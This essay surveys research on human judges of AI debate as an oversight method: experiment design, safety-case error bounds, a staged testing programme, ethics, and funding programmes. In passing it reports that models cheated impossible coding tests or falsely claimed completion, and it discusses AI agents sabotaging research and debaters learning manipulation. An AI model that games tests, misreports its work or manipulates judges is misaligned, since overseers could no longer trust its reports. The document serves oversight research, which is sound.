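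All the players were language models, and people have no rating on that scale, but the design is still worth copying. An experimenter can keep the judges the same and use debaters from four generations of models, then keep the debaters the same and use judges ranging from laypeople to specialists. If accuracy falls steadily as the gap in ability between debaters and judges widens, that would suggest judges will do worse with the next generation of models. Level accuracy is harder to interpret, because Engels and colleagues expect skill at a task to stay level until a model reaches some minimum ability, then rise, then level off again. Accuracy could stay level because the debaters are just below that minimum, then fall once newer models pass it.

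### How to test a stand-in

An LLM judge can be as accurate as people and still be a poor substitute for them, because it may misjudge different debates. If people and the model are each right in 80% of debates, they agree on every verdict when they fail on the same 20%, but on only 60% of verdicts when their errors don't overlap.

A proper test gives the same transcripts to the model and to people, then checks whether the model ranks the debate formats in the same order, fails on the same debates, and reacts to the same manipulations, such as extra length or a confident tone. A model that passes on debates about hidden stories needs to be tested again on research reports and whenever the debaters change. A model that only ranks formats correctly is still useful for eliminating weak variations before an experiment with people.

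A third option, besides people and LLM judges, is a cognitive model: a few equations that describe how a person reaches a verdict, with numbers fitted to human data. Signal detection theory, for example, separates a judge's ability to tell sound reports from flawed ones from the judge's general willingness to accept. The ability is

d′ = z(share of sound reports accepted) − z(share of flawed reports accepted)

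where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A judge who accepts 90% of sound reports and 20% of flawed ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. Suppose flawed reports become rare and the judge relaxes, accepting 97% of sound ones. If d′ stays the same, the judge will now accept 40% of flawed ones. The number of missed flaws doubles although the judge is as perceptive as before, and a short experiment can produce this prediction before anyone pays for a long one.

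Another kind of model predicts verdicts from the content of the debate:

log-odds of choosing A = a × prior belief in A + b × A's lead in evidence + c × A's lead in length

For an ideal judge, c would be zero. If b is 1 for each point on an evidence scale and c is 0.05 for every ten words, a debater can make up for evidence that is one point weaker by writing 200 more words. This tradeoff suggests how tight a word limit should be.

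Cognitive models of judges are easy to inspect and need less data than a language model does, but they include only the influences that their designers thought of. If a model leaves out judges' trust in numbered lists, a debater that discovers this trust would win debates that the model predicts it will lose. Cognitive models are therefore better for planning experiments and explaining errors than for supplying a training reward.

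### Defences of imperfect experiments

In 2019, Irving and Askell accepted that no experiment would match the final use and gave several reasons to run them anyway.

They argued that comparisons may transfer better than absolute figures. An experiment may not show that a format will be 90% accurate with future systems, but it may show that one format is better than another. This is plausible when the cause of the difference persists, such as giving judges verified quotations. But a ranking can change with the questions. For LLM judges, debate's advantage over direct answering mostly disappeared when no text was hidden from them. Training can also reverse a ranking if the format that looks better at first gives a dishonest debater more to exploit. Even a correct ranking doesn't show that either format is good enough.

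They also argued that negative results are valuable, and perhaps easier to believe than positive ones, because alignment should get harder as systems improve. A tactic that fools most judges is a problem until somebody finds a way to counter it. A finding that debate doesn't help is weaker evidence, because it may depend on weak debaters or on how much the judge could see, as the conflicting QuALITY results suggest.

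As their third defence, they wrote that "our most powerful intervention is to give up", meaning that an AI system could decline the kinds of question people judge badly. That requires knowing which kinds those are, which is hard because people can be confidently wrong. An experimenter can mix in questions that most people are known to get wrong and count how often judges decline them. If judges decline 30% of those and 30% of the easy ones, declining gives no protection. A company waiting for a release may also treat "we can't tell" as "no objection".

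### What a safety case needs from human data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* claims that human judges' systematic errors stay within some bound, and that the model simulating the judges adds only a bounded error. Trial debates on questions with known answers could support the first claim. The sketch lists three ways this evidence might fall short: nobody knows what level of error is low enough, results from mathematics may not hold where answers can't be checked, and people may have biases that nobody has thought to test for.

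How much error is acceptable depends on the use. The sketch proposes estimating how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a piece of research, then calculating whether the agent's error rate allows that many. For example, an agent might take 1,000 actions in a run and need 30 bad ones to sabotage the research. At an error rate of 1%, about ten actions will be bad, and the chance of 30 or more is below one in a million if errors are independent. At 3%, the chance is about even. An experiment that can't distinguish 1% from 3% therefore can't support this argument. Errors with a common cause occur together, so the real risk at 1% is higher than calculated.

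The first claim concerns only the errors that people share, so the experiment should measure the share of debated claims that most people judge wrongly, not average accuracy. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 1%, an experimenter needs about 300 independent claims with no majority errors, each judged by enough people to identify the majority view. The claims should come from debates between trained debaters, not from a random sample. If the bound on human error is 1% and the simulation adds at most another 1%, the combined bound is 2%.

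One round of data won't be enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life. Alignment researchers have mostly presented theirs as a justification after development. For debate, this suggests setting the tolerable error before training begins and testing judges again after every change to the debaters, the rules or the kind of work.

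### Why to expect errors on tasks without clear criteria

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that results from checkable questions will carry over to research. The paper calls a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise, meaning people's judgements about them are systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one.

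Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find. Training AI systems for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. The systems may also make mistakes no person would make and produce more work than reviewers can read carefully. In most sciences, later experiments expose bad judgements, but a company that wrongly concludes a dangerous system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

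Splitting a question into parts, as debate does, may not remove the need for judgement. The small claim a person has to judge could still be "this experiment is relevant", on which experts disagree. The parts also have to be combined, and a judge who evaluates each one correctly can still be far too confident about the whole. If ten papers each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that they all fail is at least 10%.

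Debate would be useful if the claims that debaters isolate from a report were easier to judge than the original question about the whole report. Experimenters can test this by asking one group about the whole report and another about the isolated claims, using reports for which specialists already know the answers to both.

### A staged programme for judging AI-written research reports

For example, a company might want people to decide whether it can rely on the main conclusion of an AI-written research report. The judges are researchers from neighbouring fields who have two hours per report. Two AI debaters argue about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The company considers accepting a false conclusion much worse than rejecting a true one.

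Stage 1 uses research tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can judge easily and other people can't, and research completed after the AI system's training data ends. Half the reports should reach a false conclusion. Some of these can contain flaws planted by a team paid to hide them, but others should contain mistakes that the system made by itself, which should not be hard to collect. According to developers' figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29%.

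Some judges read the report with a debate and others read it alone. The company goes on to the next stage only if debate helps, judges accept at least 70% of sound reports, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of flawed reports they accept is below 20%. With 150 independent verdicts on flawed reports, this last condition allows at most 20 acceptances. A procedure with a true acceptance rate of 10% for flawed reports would meet it more than nine times in ten, while one with a true rate of 20% would meet it about once in 40. After a failure, the team can revise the rules and try once more with new reports. If the second attempt also fails, the company ends the programme for this kind of work.

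In stage 2, the reports contain predictions about experiments that are still running. Judges record a verdict and a probability, which the experimenter locks until the results arrive. Because nobody knows the answers yet, nobody can leak them or pick errors for being easy to recognize.

The programme continues only if the data rule out a rise of more than ten percentage points in the share of false conclusions that judges accept. If that share was 10% in stage 1 and hasn't changed, the programme needs about 110 false conclusions in each stage to have an 80% chance of passing. The experimenter can't choose how many predictions will fail. If one in four does, stage 2 needs about 440 reports to include 110 false conclusions, which takes about 880 hours of judging.

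Questions that experiments settle quickly may also be easier to judge. The experimenter should compare judges' accuracy on predictions settled within a month with their accuracy on those that took six months. If judges do clearly worse on the slower ones, the programme should stop here, because the conclusions in the next stage may never be settled.

**Stage 3: disputed conclusions.** Specialists disagree about these reports and no experiment will soon settle the matter, so the experimenter can no longer measure accuracy but can still detect some failures. Two panels judge each report after reading different debates about it. Whenever they disagree about whether the conclusion is true, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of reports, their average error rate must be at least 15%. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because both panels may make the same mistake. Nineteenth-century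 physicists, for example, agreed that light travels through a medium called the ether, which does not exist.

The experimenter mixes in flawed reports from a reserve set like the one in stage 1, without telling the judges, and gives specialists two weeks to examine a random sample of the disputed reports. The company stops using the panels' verdicts if the panels disagree on more than 20% of reports or catch fewer of the known flaws than judges did in stage 1, or if the specialists find a decisive error in more than 10% of the accepted reports they examine. The reports then go to slower expert review or remain undecided. If none of these things happens, the verdicts are good enough for choosing which experiments to run next, where a mistake wastes some time, but not for deciding that a powerful system is safe to release.

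## Organising the work between social scientists and machine-learning researchers

Testing whether people can judge AI-written research requires hundreds of hours of paid judging and AI debaters trained to win. Few people can both run the judging and train the debaters well, so most of these studies will be joint projects between social scientists and machine-learning researchers.

### What each side supplies

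Social scientists know how to design an experiment so that only one thing differs between conditions, and how to measure a vague quantity like confidence on a scale with a definite meaning. They also know how to recruit people, keep them attentive and get a study through ethics review. They would look first for some of the problems in existing debate experiments. For example, Rahman and colleagues didn't assign judges to debate or consultancy at random, and Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through their study. Neither problem is specific to AI, and an experimental psychologist who read the plans beforehand would probably have objected to both.

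Machine-learning researchers supply the debaters, the training runs, the models that imitate judges, and knowledge of how a developer intends to use the verdicts. A psychologist working alone could easily test a weak debater and conclude that debate doesn't work. The psychologist might also ask a good question about people whose answer wouldn't settle anything about debate, such as how readers rate arguments that nobody rebuts.

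In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell wanted people who could design rigorous experiments on human judgement, for a specific programme of human-only debates. That job is narrower than the title suggests, though the paper lists fields from experimental psychology to political science and law. An ethnographer or an economic historian may have a lot to contribute to AI policy, but this paper doesn't make the case for hiring one.

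The job has also become more technical since 2019, because an experimenter who uses AI debaters has to program them or work with someone who can.

### A joint project in order

Suppose an AI company and a university psychology department want to know whether people can judge debates about the safety of AI-written software changes. An engineer leads for the company and a psychologist for the university. A security specialist who belongs to neither team holds the answer key. The work could go in this order:

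1. The engineer describes the intended use, including who will judge and what happens after a wrong verdict. The psychologist turns this into one main quantity, such as the share of unsafe changes that judges accept. The engineer has the last word on the use and the psychologist on the measure.
2. In the pilots, both can change anything. The psychologist decides when participants understand the task, and the engineer decides when the debaters argue well enough on both sides. The specialist removes faulty questions.
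3. The engineer freezes the debaters by saving the exact model version, instructions, settings and number of drafts per speech. The psychologist freezes the rules and the instructions to judges. After this, neither can change anything without the other's agreement.
4. The psychologist preregisters the analysis, and both leads write down the result they expect.
5. The psychologist runs the study and can stop it if participants are distressed. The engineer fixes technical faults but doesn't see accuracy by condition until data collection ends.
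6. Both teams release the transcripts, verdicts, instructions and pilot results. The company gets a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to remove confidential material, but can't block publication because it dislikes the findings.

Freezing the procedure comes before preregistration because the plan describes that particular procedure and becomes inaccurate if the engineer later swaps the debater. Releasing the data lets outsiders check the interpretation. For example, Recchia and colleagues questioned an early result on human supervision by reanalyzing the conversations behind it.

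### When the model disappears halfway

Companies withdraw and replace models on their own schedules. The simplest protection is to generate every debate before recruiting the first judge, because finished transcripts stay the same even if the model is withdrawn or replaced. Experiments with live judging can't do this, so they need either a model whose weights the team can store or a written promise from the company that the version will stay available.

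If the model changes anyway, the share of verdicts collected after the change should be the same in each condition. Suppose judges are right in 80% of debates and 70% of consultancies with the old model, and 86% and 76% with the new one. The gap is ten points with either model. But if 70% of the debates and only 30% of the consultancies happen after the change, the overall figures will be 84.2% and 71.8%, a gap of 12.4 points. Assigning participants to conditions at random throughout the study prevents most of this imbalance.

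### Publication and standards of evidence

Machine-learning researchers often post results within weeks, while a psychology journal can take a year or more to publish them. By then, few people may still be using the AI model that served as the debater. One compromise is a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The team can then post its results as soon as the analysis is done. Because reviewing the plan also takes months, the team can include a rule for choosing the debater, such as the highest-ranked openly available model on the day the debates are generated.

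Irving and Askell were not very worried about results going out of date, because "The algorithms may change; humans will not." Their argument is more convincing for a finding such as people's preference for longer arguments than for a figure such as 88% accuracy. People may also change as they get used to talking with AI systems. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), a report on a workshop of computer and social scientists, the barrier participants named most often was a lack of theory about how people and AI systems interact.

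Each discipline also tends to overlook a source of random variation that the other takes seriously. A psychologist would not draw conclusions about people from one participant, but might accept debaters from a single training run. Suppose judges' accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of six points. With 1,000 independent verdicts on one run, the standard error for the training method is still more than six points, because more verdicts only make the estimate for that run more precise. Spreading the same number of verdicts over four runs reduces the error to about 3.3 points.

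### Access to unreleased models

An outside researcher who studies only public models may miss the most important AI debaters. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that research involving full-scale reinforcement learning, or full access to the internals of the most capable models, is easiest inside an AI company. But he also says that when he left Google DeepMind, he wrongly thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged there, and that independent groups could do much more than he had expected.

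Experiments on judges suit outside groups better than most alignment research does, because judges need only the transcripts. A company can generate debates with an unreleased model and share the text. The psychologists running the experiment still need to know how the company produced the transcripts. For example, if engineers discarded the debates in which the model conceded, judges will see a model that never concedes, even though it sometimes does.

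### Misleading people who have agreed to it

Every debate experiment involves trying to convince some people of something false. Experimenters can make this less of an ethical problem by telling participants beforehand. A consent form might read: "One of these two speakers is defending a false answer. We will tell you which one at the end." This reveals nothing that the experimenter needs to hide. If only 5% of the answers are false and the experimenter wants to conceal that rate, the form can truthfully say "some of the answers are false."

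Irving and Askell planned to tell participants whether a speaker was a person or a machine, but Carro and colleagues didn't tell participants in their hybrid discussions that they were talking to LLMs. Ethics boards generally accept this kind of concealment only if the study couldn't work without it and the risk is small, and they expect participants to learn the truth afterwards.

A bigger concern is that participants may go home believing something false. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, some judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A study like this leaves people misinformed about a disease unless someone corrects them. The debriefing should explain what was wrong with the false argument as well as give the right answer, because people often keep relying on misinformation after a bare correction. The experimenter can then ask the question again to check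 that the debriefing worked.

This can conflict with the design, because a study that tests the same judges twice may have to withhold the answers until the end. The easiest solution is to use invented stories in those studies and keep medical questions for studies that finish in a day.

Trained debaters may learn to use threats or flattery that nobody described to the ethics board, so someone on the team should read a sample of speeches from each new version before participants see any. Removing the worst speeches protects participants but also makes the debater look less effective than it is, so the team should report how many it removed.

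People who play dishonest debaters need protection too. They should be able to refuse a topic, and released transcripts should not contain their names. A transcript in which an identifiable contractor argues that vaccines don't work could damage that person's reputation for years.

### What became of OpenAI's call

When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019, it said it planned to hire social scientists to work on these questions full time. Several of its researchers had already helped to organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati, and the group was still meeting regularly, partly to work out what questions to ask. Irving and Askell admitted in the paper that they lacked the experience outside machine learning to specify all the experiments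 they needed.

The CASBS meetings don't seem to have led to a published debate experiment. OpenAI continued its own work with the physics debates of 2019, and other groups later ran larger experiments with human judges. Jobs for people who could run such experiments alongside machine-learning researchers seem to have stayed rare for some years.

Google DeepMind tried putting both kinds of expertise in one team. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues say that deciding when to trust a person or an AI system is a question for psychology, philosophy, education and human-computer interaction, and that they broadened their team's expertise accordingly. A single team avoids the delays of a partnership between institutions, but its psychologists may find it harder than outsiders would to publish a result that embarrasses the company.

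Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and then, in 2024, to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where the 2019 questions became part of a funding programme.

### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Its cognitive-science agenda treats human supervision as a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested participants to a good outcome. Among the questions UK AISI wants researchers to answer are these:

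- Does training improve if developers give less weight to verdicts that a rater was unsure of, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy?
- Is it worth giving raters more time if this means collecting fewer verdicts?
- When people can question a more capable model, which questions help them most, and do they ask those questions?
- Do people ignore a weaker AI assistant, or follow it too closely?
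- Does cross-examination help in debates between people, and can people carry out prover-estimator debate?
- Do small changes in the input to a debate change its outcome?
- How can people who audit an AI system's actions stay alert when nearly all of the actions are harmless?

The question about time shows why the two disciplines need each other. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time after two minutes and 75% after ten. An hour of judging then allows 30 quick verdicts or six slow ones. If errors are independent, the majority of the 30 is right about 99% of the time and the majority of the six about 90%, counting ties as half right. An engineer would choose the quick verdicts. But if hurried raters all make the same mistake, extra verdicts don't help, and only an experiment with people can show how often that happens.

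More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sought funding. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, after new partners raised the total to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. The announcement describes three projects, which concern an AI system built to be easy to inspect, the economics of rules and information, and a more predictable way of training models. Cognitive science is among the fields funded, but none of these three projects tests human judges.

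The programme gave researchers support that a university often can't. The UK government announced up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch, and shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor. But AISI's terms were to pay monthly in arrears, subject to progress reports, which is awkward for a study that has to pay hundreds of judges as it goes. AISI would consider paying in advance only in exceptional cases.

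AISI had expected to open another round in the summer of 2026. AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely that year, though other academic grants would follow. Irving decided to leave AISI and start a nonprofit, since named Resolution. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites theorists, empiricists, engineers and operations staff to apply. Resolution's first research areas include scalable oversight, which could involve experiments on judges, but cognitive science is not a separate area.

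### Two meetings for new disciplines

AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI held an Alignment Conference in October 2025 to interest researchers from other fields in alignment. In his keynote, Irving estimated that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, mostly spent on a handful of approaches. He urged alignment researchers to write down concrete problems in the language of each discipline and to say what each version leaves out, according to Edmund Lau's write-up, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*.

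For a psychologist, "does debate work?" could become "does a rebuttal still protect people from a false message after the sender has learned from thousands of earlier reactions?" A psychologist would know how to test this version, but it leaves out whether the honest debater can find the rebuttal.

The second meeting was a half-day workshop for the 2026 conference of the Cognitive Science Society. Its organisers, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, wrote in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that their field has so far had little influence on how companies develop the most capable AI systems. They set four questions: what AI systems should be aligned to, how weaker agents can supervise stronger ones, how talking with AI systems changes people's values, and what human feedback measures.

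This invitation was much broader than the one in 2019. The organisers hoped to attract linguists, anthropologists and philosophers as well as experimenters, and most of the planned talks were about values or how people and AI systems work together. They set aside 30 minutes for small groups to discuss which experiments would most advance the field, which is enough time to start collaborations but not to design a study.

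### The case that alignment is a human problem

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris and colleagues start from the fact that people already delegate important work to other people. This is tolerably safe because social norms and institutions constrain those who do the work. AI agents lack these constraints, work faster than anyone can follow, and make mistakes that people don't expect. Their safety therefore depends heavily on human supervision, which has five bottlenecks:

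- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- People hold different values, and some of their disagreements aren't errors.
- Nobody has enough attention to check everything.
- People find it hard to work out what would have happened if the system had acted differently.
- People can't verify work that requires expertise they lack.

Debate mainly addresses judges' lack of attention and expertise, since an opponent can direct the judge to the doubtful step and explain it. It may also reduce some biases. It helps much less with conflicting values, because two careful judges can read the same debate and disagree without either being wrong.

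Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but other researchers draw different conclusions from similar premises. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) warns that fitting AI systems to observed human preferences before release can build human biases into them. Voudouris and colleagues also consider human judgement biased, but they want to measure and strengthen it. Which response is better depends on whether researchers can recognize a bias, which is possible on questions with an answer key but often not on questions of value.

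LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a governance question about whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. A debate experiment might show that judges are right 90% of the time, but no experiment, however well designed, can settle who should choose the judges or who should bear the consequences of the other 10%.

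The claim that alignment is largely a human problem also goes further than the research on debate can support. For example, the problem of obfuscated arguments doesn't depend on the judge making a mistake, so studying judges more closely won't solve it.

### How many people would it take?

Irving and Askell wrote in 2019 that aligning a very advanced system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions, such as answering questions or judging debates. They only said they couldn't rule out numbers this large, even if AI systems learned much of what they needed from books and the internet. They did not calculate the figures from data. Nobody knew how many human judgements the training would need, and they reasoned that more judgements mean less noise and more safety.

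The upper end, ten million debates, is less extreme than it sounds. At ten minutes each, the debates would take about 1.7 million hours to judge, or about 170 hours for each of 10,000 people, which is a month of full-time work. At $20 an hour, the judging would cost about $33 million. Finding and training 10,000 good judges would probably be harder than paying them, and Irving and Askell expected to need many social scientists to do it.

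If LLM judges give most of the verdicts during training, the number of interactions looks too high. Irving said in his 2025 keynote that researchers still check samples of data and outputs by hand after automating the rest, so human judgement and its biases remain part of the process.

The estimate of how many people are needed may be more reliable. The experiment sketched earlier, which retests people as debaters train, needs 9,000 verdicts from 1,800 people. A developer who repeated it for each of five kinds of work with each of four new models a year would need 180,000 verdicts a year, far fewer than millions. But if every test required people who had never judged these debaters, the developer would have to recruit 36,000 people a year.
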